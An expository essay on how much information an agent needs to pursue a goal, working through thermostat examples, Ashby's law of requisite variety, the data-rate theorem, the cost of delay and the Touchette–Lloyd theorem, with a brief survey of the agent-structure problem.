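# How much information an agent must process to pursue a goal

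## Goals, agents and how information is measured

A thermostat set to hold a room at 20 °C measures the air temperature, compares the reading with the setting, and turns a heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which changes the next reading. Control engineers, biologists and AI researchers use the same loop to describe far more complicated systems. An *agent*, in this broad sense, is any system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect its surroundings, which are called its *environment*. A *goal* is a condition on outcomes, which may be a set of acceptable states (any temperature between 19 and 21 °C), a reward to maximise, or a sequence of states to reach. The information an agent must process to pursue a goal is the information that must travel round this loop, together with what the agent must keep, for it to achieve the goal reliably.

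The loop also includes the agent's internal state. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post by the research group Dovetail, describes the full cycle. The environment emits an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and that state determines the action. The action and the environment's old state together produce the environment's new state. In a cheap thermostat, the internal state is little more than the position of a switch. A robot vacuum cleaner can have a richer internal state, since it might keep track of where it has already been, an example that *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives when discussing a standard textbook classification of agents. At the far extreme is AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as choosing each action as a function of all previous actions, observations and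 rewards.

### Sensing, modelling and responding

To pursue a goal, an agent must sense, model and respond, and it can fail at any one of these while doing the others well. Sensing is taking in information. Modelling is keeping some of that information and using it to make predictions. Responsiveness is how, and how soon, the agent's actions change with circumstances. For example, a thermostat mounted above a radiator senses the room's temperature badly. A thermostat with a perfect sensor but no record of how slowly the room warms will start heating too late for the morning. A thermostat with both the sensor and the record will still let the room get cold if its switch is stuck off.

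A goal is usually stated at a higher level than sensor readings or actions. "Keep the room warm" doesn't specify a sensor reading or a switch position, so something has to connect the goal to both. For a thermostat, the manufacturer and whoever chose its spot on the wall make that connection. If the reading is 20 °C there but the temperature is 16 °C by the window, the thermostat has worked correctly and the room is still cold. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made the same observation about people in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They wrote that someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order.

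The modern question largely starts with that short essay. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what a system does next. On this account, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, but a clock has only the purpose its designer had for it, because its movement does not tend towards any particular final condition.

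Rosenblueth and his co-authors held that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior". Those signals can arrive before the action begins. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any nerve signal to correct the movement once it has started, so whatever information guides the strike must arrive beforehand. They also give the example of a machine that is set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. In that case, the information about the target presumably reached the person who aimed the machine rather than the machine itself.

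Continuous feedback works better than a single aimed strike when the target moves, but it can make a machine oscillate. When the machine overshoots, the error signal turns it back, and if each overshoot is larger than the last, the swings grow until it misses the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, whose hands oscillate more and more widely as they bring a glass towards the mouth. The machine's sensing and goal are intact, but its corrections come at the wrong strength or the wrong moment.

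Prediction is one remedy for acting late, and the essay ranks behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source, a cat runs towards where the mouse will be, and throwing a stone at a moving target requires forecasting the paths of both the stone and the target. How well a creature or machine can predict is limited by its sensors and its internal organisation. A bloodhound's nose registers where the scent is and how strong, which is too little for extrapolation, and a photoelectric cell is no use for tracking without a structure that can interpret its output. The essay argues from familiar cases without measurements, and it offers its claim about the cerebellum only as a suggestion. Its ranking also has no quantities, so it can't be used to work out how much more information the cat needs than the amoeba.

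### Counting in bits

The quantity to count was information, not energy. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a retrospective from within cybernetics, describes how the problem turned out to be one of signals in closed paths: "It was information that went around the circuit." Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides the units for measuring that information.

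*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a random quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because most tosses turn out the way anyone would have guessed.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one quantity removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another. Let the room be in one of four equally likely bands: below 18 °C, 18 to 20, 20 to 22, or above 22. Its state X then has an entropy of 2 bits. The thermostat's action A is to heat in the two lower bands and not in the two upper ones. A person who can see only that the heater is on can rule out two bands and remains unsure between the other two, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. So

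I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

A thermometer that tells all four bands apart takes in 2 bits, but the switch's setting depends on only one of them. The amount of information an agent senses and the amount its actions depend on can differ greatly. If the switch misfires at random one time in ten, the mutual information between the temperature and the switch's setting falls to about 0.53 bits, which is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten.

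Mutual information measures only how much the thermostat's action depends on the temperature. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room and leaves a cold one alone, still has exactly 1 bit of mutual information with the temperature. The amount also varies with how the possibilities are divided and how likely each one is. Dividing the temperature into sixteen equally likely bands raises its entropy to 4 bits, but an on-off switch can still carry at most 1 bit per decision.

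### Policies and environments

A *policy* is the rule, deterministic or random, that maps what an agent has observed (and its goal, if it is given one) to its next action. Most exact results about policies assume a *controlled Markov process*, an environment whose next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on its present state and the action taken. For example, a room with three states (cold, comfortable, hot) and two actions (heater on, heater off) can be modelled this way by specifying the probability of each next state for each of the six combinations of state and action.

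Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) use this setting in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They assume the agent sees the exact state and always takes the same action in the same state, so n states and m actions give mⁿ possible policies, or eight for the room. They define a goal as rewards attached to states and added up over time, as is usual in reinforcement learning (training by reward), but acknowledge a debate over whether this captures everything people mean by a goal.

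Real agents seldom see the exact state of their environment. *Partial observability* means that observations do not fully reveal the state. The standard way to handle it is to keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the states the environment may be in, given everything observed so far. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has left a window open in the next room, where the thermostat has no sensor. Ten minutes of heating fail to warm the room 80% of the time if the window is open and 20% of the time if it is shut. After one such failure, the probability that the window is open rises from 10% to about 31%, and after a second, independent failure it rises to 64%. An agent can reach that last figure only by carrying information forward from one reading to the next.

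*Regret* is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable performance. If the best possible controller would keep a room in range for 95% of the hours in a winter and the installed one does so for 80%, its regret is 15 percentage points. An agent with a weak heater in a very cold January may have low regret even if the room is often too cold, because no controller could have done much better with that heater.

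### Three things that people call a model

People often misunderstand one another when they discuss whether an agent "has a model" of its environment, because "model" has at least three meanings.

The weakest form is a correlation. The metal strip inside an old thermostat bends with the temperature, so it shares information with the room, as a freezing puddle does with the air around it. Next comes an estimate of the environment's present state, such as the vacuum cleaner's record of where it has been or the 64% for the window. The strongest is a *world model*, an approximation of the probabilities with which actions change the environment's state. A heating controller has a small world model if it can work out that the bedroom needs forty minutes of heat to reach 20 °C, and so start the boiler at 6:20 to have the room warm by 7:00. In practice, the three differ in which questions they let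 a system answer. For example, neither the strip nor a perfect record of the present temperature is enough to predict what would happen if the heating stayed off all night.

Researchers often use the term "world model" more loosely than this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is. It distinguishes uses that emphasize understanding the present situation from those that emphasize simulating what happens next, and argues that for physical systems understanding should come first. Harwood and colleagues mean something an agent can use to make predictions, however partial. A model can also be something an observer attributes to a system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) revisit an old claim that every good regulator must be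 a model of what it regulates. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment, but those beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the regulator.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists a thermostat as having no model of its own, only one "implicit in design". That seems right. Its designer knew that current through the heater warms the room, and the wiring reflects that knowledge, but no part of the device could use it to predict anything.

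### Whether success reveals what is inside

In the same year as the feedback essay, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the world, on which they can try out actions before taking them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that machines do not need built-in representations, because "the world is its own best model". They differ over whether an agent needs a model to do well, or whether agents that do well only sometimes have one.

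Researchers in AI safety now pursue a version of this as the agent-structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must have the inner parts of an agent. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* credits a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant with raising the problem in their field, and John Wentworth with popularizing it. Researchers hope to prove a *selection theorem*, a result that infers something about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. Wentworth's 2022 post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes an ambitious version, which would show that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth had no proof, and the later Dovetail post describes its own version as not yet precise enough to be a conjecture.

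A policy can perform well without a world model or any planning. In an easy environment, a simple rule may be enough. For example, keeping to the left-hand wall always reaches the exit of a maze without loops. In other environments, any policy that performs well could be matched by a look-up table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes to exclude such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, since the tables grow exponentially with the number of steps. With one yes-or-no observation per step, a table that covers twenty steps needs over a million rows. However, a limit that is too tight excludes every policy that performs well. Filling in a million rows correctly may also require a model, in which case the structure exists in the process that produced the table.

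Failure is no better than success as evidence. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that the best player at a poker table may lose through bad luck, and concludes that one must consider what a system could do under other conditions.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, since it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent, even though it blocks the water perfectly, because it would do nothing new if the pipe were wider.

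In one worked example, a mouse chooses between two squares on an icy floor. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change, for instance through repeated trials, will go left. An experimenter who can vary how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is likely to be can find out which part of the system is making a decision and what the decision is for.

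The thermostat fails this test. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would still switch the device on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts and the frozen policy it produces generally does not. A frozen policy might still adapt while it runs if it receives a record of its own recent actions and their results, so having fixed parameters does not by itself mean that a system fails the test. Passing the test requires evidence about the effects of one's actions, which is distinct from evidence about the current state of the world and is not needed to hold a room at 20 °C.

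*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the definition relies on a distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanism" variables, which set how the ordinary ones depend on each other, without a rule for telling them apart. The same situation contains an agent when modelled with mechanism variables but not when modelled without them. The procedure for finding agents is also theoretical, and nobody could simply run it on a deployed system. Kenton and colleagues concede that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends this point to agency in general, arguing that it always depends on several prior choices, including where the agent stops and the environment begins. That boundary affects how many bits are counted. A thermostat on its own needs one bit per decision and no knowledge of heaters, but if the engineers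 who designed it are counted as part of the agent, the total includes whatever they first had to find out about heaters.

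## The number and speed of responses

A thermostat with an on-off switch has two responses. Whether two are enough depends on how the weather can affect the room and how exact the goal is. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out the minimum number of responses by treating regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes.

### Ashby's table game

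In this game, one player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. Ashby's example had nine rows, three columns and letters for outcomes. A version with six rows can describe a heated room. Suppose that with the heater off, six kinds of night cool the room from 21 °C by one to six degrees. Suppose also that the heater's low setting adds two degrees and its high setting adds four.

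| Cooling overnight | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 2 degrees | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| 3 degrees | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 4 degrees | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| 5 degrees | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 6 degrees | 15 | 17 | 19 |

No column contains the same temperature twice, and Ashby's argument depends on this. Two kinds of night can therefore end at the same temperature only if the regulator uses different settings for them. With three settings, at most three kinds of night can end at any one temperature, so the six kinds must produce at least two temperatures. The best rule produces exactly two, 19 and 20 °C, by leaving the heater off on the two mildest kinds of night and setting it to low on the middle two and high on the coldest two.

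The same argument works for a table of any size. With r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c different outcomes remain. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, where *variety* is the number of distinct states a thing can take. He usually counted variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

For the heater this is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3, or about 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit, which is two outcomes.

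If the goal is exactly 20 °C, this heater fails on three of the six kinds of night, and no better rule for choosing among its settings would reduce that number. It would need six settings, but three are enough if 19 and 20 °C are equally acceptable. The minimum number of responses is the number of disturbances divided by the number of acceptable outcomes, so a coarser goal needs fewer responses.

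An agent with the minimum number of responses can still fail if they are the wrong ones. If 21 °C is also acceptable, the minimum falls to two settings, but no pair of the three settings in the table is enough. A heater with settings that add one degree and four degrees would work.

Ashby also proved a version in terms of entropy. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and O for the outcome. His condition on the columns becomes the assumption that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

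H(O) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The bracket is the mutual information between disturbance and response. If the six kinds of night are equally likely and the heater follows the best rule, the bracket is 1.58 bits and 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature remains. A heater that chose among its three settings at random would have just as many responses, but the bracket would be zero and at least 2.58 bits would remain. Varied responses are useful only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. (A related entropy bound limits how much observation can add to control that works blind.)

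The count and the entropy can lead to quite different conclusions when some disturbances are rare. Suppose the three coldest kinds of night make up 1% of nights in total. The entropy of the weather then falls to about 1.67 bits, so with three settings the remaining uncertainty about the temperature must be at least 0.08 bits. The count doesn't change, because six kinds of night still produce at least two temperatures. A guarantee for every night therefore requires the count, but the entropy is enough if only the average matters.

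Since the response has to depend on the disturbance, information about the disturbance has to reach the regulator. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. It needs at most 10 bits per second to track them, well within the 2,000 its optic nerve can carry. In another, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His signallers can send him only 576,000 bits a day in total, less than 6% of what complete regulation would require. But he doesn't need complete regulation to win the battle, because most of those ten million bits make no difference to whether he wins.

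The environment may also absorb some disturbances on its own. Suppose better insulation makes the two mildest kinds of night cool the room by one degree, the middle two by two degrees and the coldest two by three. Each outcome now appears twice in a column. Ashby showed that if each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log k, which is 1 bit here. Three settings that add zero, one and two degrees are now enough to hold the room at exactly 20 °C. Ashby's biological example is the tortoise, whose shell reduces the effects of many different blows and bites to almost nothing. By contrast, a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each attack differently.

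The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment could refute it, as Ashby pointed out, but it can be misapplied. He claimed, for example, that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". He valued this statement for being exact and left its truth to be tested. But it counts the dictator's own responses and ignores the variety that subordinates, habits and institutions had already removed before anything reached him. The law can't give a number for a country without a table of that country, which nobody has.

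### An unstable system on a limited channel

Ashby's game starts afresh with each disturbance. In many real systems, the error left over from one moment carries into the next and grows, as happens with a stick balanced on a palm. The simplest model of this is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + n(t),

where x is the deviation from the target, u is the controller's action, and n is noise of size at most w. Left alone, any deviation doubles at every step.

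Suppose a sensor measures x exactly but can send the controller only one of M messages per step. If the controller knows that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L, the message tells it which of M parts x is in, and at least one part has length L/M or more. During the next step the doubling stretches that part to 2L/M, and the noise adds w at each end. The controller's action can shift the interval but cannot shorten it. In the worst case, then, the new length is at least

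2L/M + 2w.

With two possible messages, or one bit, per step, the interval grows by 2w at every step without limit. With three, its length settles at 6w, so the controller can keep x within 3w of the target. The controller therefore needs more than one bit per step, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits is enough.

One bit is enough to control a slower-growing system. If deviations grow by a factor a between 1 and 2, the bit only has to indicate which side of the target the system is on. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the greatest deviation as w/(1 − a/2). This is 4w when a is 1.5 and 20w when a is 1.9, and it grows without bound as a approaches 2.

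Kostina and her co-authors proved that the minimum number of messages per step is the whole-number part of a, plus one, even if the noise is occasionally very large. Such noise can push x outside the interval that the messages divide up, so in their scheme the sensor occasionally uses a message to report whether x is still inside. If x is outside, the controller stops acting and widens the interval by a large factor at each step until it contains x again. The controller has to remember past messages to do this, because it can interpret "left" or "right" only if it knows which interval the message refers to.

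If the number of possible messages may vary from step to step, an *average* of just over 1 bit is enough for the doubling system. For example, the sensor could report only every tenth step. Over ten steps, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 1,024, so a report with 1,025 possible messages is just enough, at an average of about 1.0001 bits per step. However, noise accumulates for ten steps between reports, and the deviation can exceed a million times w, whereas with three possible messages at every step it never exceeds 3w. *Anytime Reliable Codes for Stabilizing Plants over Erasure Channels* (2011) also warns that a system approaching the minimum rate in this way may be stable but still perform unacceptably because of the delay.

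The general result is the *data-rate theorem*. A linear system with several variables has particular patterns of deviation that grow or shrink by a fixed factor per step. These factors are its *eigenvalues*, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and an eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude is greater than 1. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which describe oscillations, so the theorem uses magnitudes.) To keep the system from running away, the average data rate R, in bits per step, must satisfy

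R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over the unstable eigenvalues.

For example, a system with eigenvalues 2, 4 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Nair, Evans and colleagues explain this sum in terms of volume in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. The region of possible states grows eightfold in volume at every step along the two unstable directions, so the messages must divide it into more than eight parts on average. This extends the interval argument for the doubling system to more dimensions.

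Several groups proved versions of the theorem around the early 2000s. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general noise-free versions, and Nair and Evans with one for noisy systems. *Feedback control under data rate constraints*, a 2007 overview by Nair, Fagnani, Zampieri and Evans, covers similar trade-offs between the data rate and other aims, such as reaching the target region quickly and not straying far afterwards.

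Stable eigenvalues add nothing to the sum, so a stable system needs no bits to stay bounded. If deviations halve at every step instead of doubling, x settles within 2w of the target even if the controller does nothing. Keeping x closer than that requires information. One bit per step would reduce the greatest deviation from 2w to about 1.33w, and no amount of information could bring it below w. An ordinary room is stable in this sense, since without heating it drifts towards the outdoor temperature and stays near it. The minimum given by the data-rate theorem for a thermostat is therefore zero bits. The thermostat still needs its one bit because its goal is to keep the room at 20 °C rather than at the outdoor temperature.

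The theorem assumes that the controller knows the system's dynamics. If the growth factor could instead be anything from 1 to 3 and could change at every step, no data rate would be enough, because even with x known exactly, the best action could leave a deviation as large as the present one, and the noise would add to it. *Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations* (2015) derives similar limits for uncertainty about both the growth factor and the effect of the controller's actions. The required rate becomes infinite when the total uncertainty exceeds a certain level.

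The theorem also assumes that messages arrive without errors. If messages can be garbled, a mistake that lasts d steps lets x grow by a factor of 2ᵈ. If the chance of a mistake lasting one more step were 1 in 8, for instance, deviations twice as large would be only about eight times as rare. Sahai and Mitter prove in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that, for a broad class of noisy channels, the probability of a large deviation cannot fall faster than a power of its size. An engineer who checked only that the channel's capacity exceeded the theorem's minimum could therefore underestimate how often the system goes far out of range.

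### The cost of delay

Suppose the controller in the doubling system receives exact observations, with no limit on bits. If the observation is current, the controller can cancel 2x(t) completely, leaving only the new noise, so the deviation is at most w. If the observation is one step old, the controller can predict x(t) only to within w. Doubling turns that error into 2w and the new noise adds w, for a total of 3w. If the observation is two steps old, the prediction may be wrong by 3w, which becomes 6w + w = 7w. No action can guarantee a smaller deviation, because noise in either direction would fit the same observations, and an action that helps in one case makes the other worse.

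The cost of delay depends heavily on how fast deviations grow. The table gives the unavoidable deviation when observations are exact but late.

| Growth factor per step | Fresh | One step old | Two steps old | Ten steps old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | w | 1.5w | 1.75w | just under 2w |
| 1 | w | 2w | 3w | 11w |
| 2 | w | 3w | 7w | 2,047w |

In the doubling system, the deviation can reach 3w whether the agent receives an exact reading one step late or one of three possible messages on time. With four possible messages on time, it can reach only 2w. Yet Kostina and colleagues proved that a constant delay does not change the minimum number of possible messages. That minimum ensures only that the deviation stays within some limit, which could be a large one such as 2,047w.

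Stick balancing shows that a task can be hard even when it requires few bits per second. For a stick with its weight at the top, a small tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds if the stick is one metre long, and every 0.11 seconds if it is 25 centimetres long. At one bit per doubling, the minimum rates are about 4.5 and 9 bits per second, which is very little for a human eye. But *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) puts human sensorimotor delays at around 100 milliseconds, and longer for vision, and concludes that vision limits performance because of its delay, while the muscles do not. By the time the hand responds, the short stick's tilt has roughly doubled.

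Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, tested how delay and coarseness combine in people. Their subjects used a gaming steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. The experimenters delayed the display, made the wheel's effect coarser, or did both. In the model they used, deviations persist without growing (a growth factor of 1), and the greatest error is the sum of a term for delay and a term for the limited data rate. When they imposed both handicaps, the subjects' error was about the sum of the two separate effects. The published curves are averages over only four people, so the experiment is decent but limited evidence for the model, and it covers only one task.

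The terms would not add so simply in an unstable system. With three messages per step, the doubling system's greatest deviations are 3w, 7w and 15w for fresh, one-step-old and two-step-old messages. These exceed the deviations with exact observations by 2w, 4w and 8w, because the imprecision of the coarse messages also doubles with each step the controller waits.

A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few wide axons (nerve fibres), which are fast, or many narrow ones, which are slower but carry more information in total. Nakahira and colleagues argue that the body uses each design where it suits the task. The vestibular nerve, which carries signals about head movements, has about 20,000 axons, and the eyes can compensate for those movements within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million much thinner axons, and visual tracking takes about 100 milliseconds. A knock to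 the head comes without warning, so speed matters most. A moving object is often predictable, and if the warning is longer than the delay, only precision matters. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024), which adapts this work, shows that a layer of slow but accurate vision combined with a layer of fast but inaccurate reflexes is optimal in a simplified model of sensorimotor control.

Readers can check the difference themselves. A hand waved in front of a still head starts to blur at one or two cycles per second, but a still hand stays sharp when the head shakes at up to about twenty cycles per second.

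### Nonlinear systems

Ashby's law holds unchanged for nonlinear systems, since a table can list the outcomes of any process. The data-rate theorem holds in a more limited form. Nair and colleagues proved that for a smooth, noise-free system that the sensor observes fully, the minimum rate for holding the system at a chosen point is the same sum of logarithms, computed from the eigenvalues of the system's linear approximation at that point. A pendulum hanging down with a little friction needs no bits to stay there, while balancing it upright takes several per second. The rate a nonlinear system requires therefore depends on the goal.

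That result is also about the long-run average data rate. The proof first uses a large but finite rate to bring the system close to the target, then a rate near the minimum. The first phase is short, so it doesn't affect the long-run average, but without it a controller might not reach the target at all. Nair and colleagues say their scheme is not meant as a practical control law.

For a linear system, the same theorem covers holding the system at a point, keeping it within a region, and recovering from anywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that these are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems. A requirement that the state stay bounded can also be met trivially. For example, a stick that has fallen on the floor can't fall any further, so its tilt is bounded even though it isn't balanced.

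The figures w, 3w and 7w are still a good approximation near the target, where a smooth system behaves almost linearly. Further away, the error may grow faster or slower than doubling, and the controller may be unable to act strongly enough to correct it. Suppose the controller's action in the doubling system cannot exceed U. Once the deviation is larger than U, doubling adds more than the controller can take away, and even perfect observation from then on cannot guarantee a recovery. The controller can withstand the worst noise only if U is at least 2w with fresh observations, 4w when they are one step old, and 8w when they are two steps old.

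## What observation adds to control

A heater on a timer can warm a room every morning without a thermometer. To find out what a thermometer adds, one has to compare control that uses it with the best possible control without it. An agent's control is *blind* (open-loop) if it chooses actions independently of the environment's state, and *sighted* (closed-loop) if its actions depend on that state.

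Earplugs are blind controllers because the foam does the same thing to every sound. Cutting the sound pressure to a tenth also cuts the range of pressures at the eardrum to a tenth, which removes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the pressure at any moment. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy, so their output depends on the noise, but that dependence doesn't guarantee quiet. If the inverted copy of a steady 500-hertz tone arrives one millisecond (half a cycle) late, it doubles the sound pressure.

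### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, a post about the theorem described below, illustrates the value of observation with a game. A computer draws one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy.

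A player who sees nothing can enter any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 for two of the 32 possible draws and equals the draw for the other 30. The output's entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 ≈ 4.94 bits, slightly less than the draw's 5 bits.

A player who sees the first k bits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones. There are 2ᵏ things the player might see and one guess for each, so the player can match 2ᵏ of the 32 strings. For k up to 4, the string 00000 is never among them, but it comes out as 00000 anyway. That makes 2ᵏ + 1 draws with the same output, and the entropy is

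5 − ((2ᵏ + 1)/32) × log₂(2ᵏ + 1).

A player who sees all five bits always matches, and the entropy is zero.

| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed by the latest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | – |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.83 |

The fifth bit removes more entropy than the first four together. Each bit doubles the chance of a match, so the first raises it from 1/32 to only 1/16, while the fifth raises it from 1/2 to 1. An observation that is nearly useless to one agent can therefore be decisive for another that already knows more.

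### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The total entropy a controller can remove is limited, even though a single bit of information removed 2.83 bits of entropy in the last row. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved that for each bit of information a controller gathers, it can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind control could remove. Their proof treats the controller, the system and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. They gave a more direct proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

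Write X for the environment's state before the action, A for the action, and Y for the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

The left side is the entropy the agent removes. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the action and the starting state, which is zero for a blind agent. B is the most entropy that any blind agent could remove from *any* starting distribution.

In the guessing game, B is 1 bit. A blind player would remove that much if the computer drew only 00000 and 11111, each half the time, because entering 11111 would always give 00000. No other starting distribution lets a blind player remove more. The limit for a player who sees all five bits is therefore 1 + 5 = 6 bits, and that player removes 5. A player who sees four bits removes only 2.17 of a possible 1 + 4 = 5 bits, which is why seeing the fifth bit can remove another 2.83.

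The 2004 proof has four steps.

1. Consider only the occasions on which the agent takes one particular action, a. On those occasions it does the same thing whatever the state, exactly as a blind agent would. The entropy therefore falls by at most B, and H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − B.
2. This holds for every action, so it holds on average: H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
3. Learning which action the agent took can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Hence H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
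4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information, which completes the proof.

The first step requires B to cover all starting distributions, because the states in which an agent takes a given action may be quite unlike the full range of states it faces. *Proof Explained* uses a harsher version of the game to show what goes wrong otherwise. In this version, a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. Suppose the computer draws 01111 or 11111 with equal probability. A player who sees the first bit always matches, which removes 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. The best blind player is wrong half the time and ends with about 3.48 bits of entropy, an increase of 2.48. If B were −2.48, the sighted player could remove at most −1.48 bits, but that player removes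 1. The true value of B in this game is 0, which a blind player achieves when there is only one string to guess, so the limit for the sighted player is exactly 1 bit.

The theorem is also a simple selection theorem, because an observer can use it to infer something about the agent from its results. A player who removes more than 1 bit in the original game can't be blind. For the player who sees four bits, the 2.17 bits removed imply at least 1.17 bits of information, well short of the true 4. The estimate improves if the computer draws only strings that end in 1. The same player then always matches and removes 4 bits, which implies at least 3 bits of information in the original game and all 4 in the harsher one. Environments in which blind control does badly are better for testing whether an agent observes.

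B can also be negative. In the doubling system of the last section, each step adds 1 bit of entropy, and a blind action can only shift the deviation, so B is at most −1. A controller therefore needs at least 1 bit per step just to stop the entropy from growing, which agrees with the data-rate theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd simulated a less regular case, the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which x becomes r·x·(1 − x) at each step. Their controller held x near a chosen point by adjusting r slightly. For one setting, small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, so to hold x within a given interval, a controller must measure it to within an interval about two-thirds as wide. Over about 10,000 simulated trajectories, a controller whose sensor rounded its readings came close to this limit. With random sensor noise, the same controller did noticeably worse than the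 best the limit allows.

### Information that goes unused

An agent needs information to beat the best blind result, but information alone is not enough. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of mutual information with the draw. That player never matches, so the output keeps its full 5 bits of entropy, slightly more than the best blind result.

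A less obvious mistake is to rely too heavily on a sensor. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature and the sensor's error both vary at random, following identical bell curves. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that corrects by the full reading replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, which is just as large on average, so it removes no entropy. Correcting by half the reading removes half a bit, the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd give the right fraction for other cases as P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the deviation and N that of the sensor's error.

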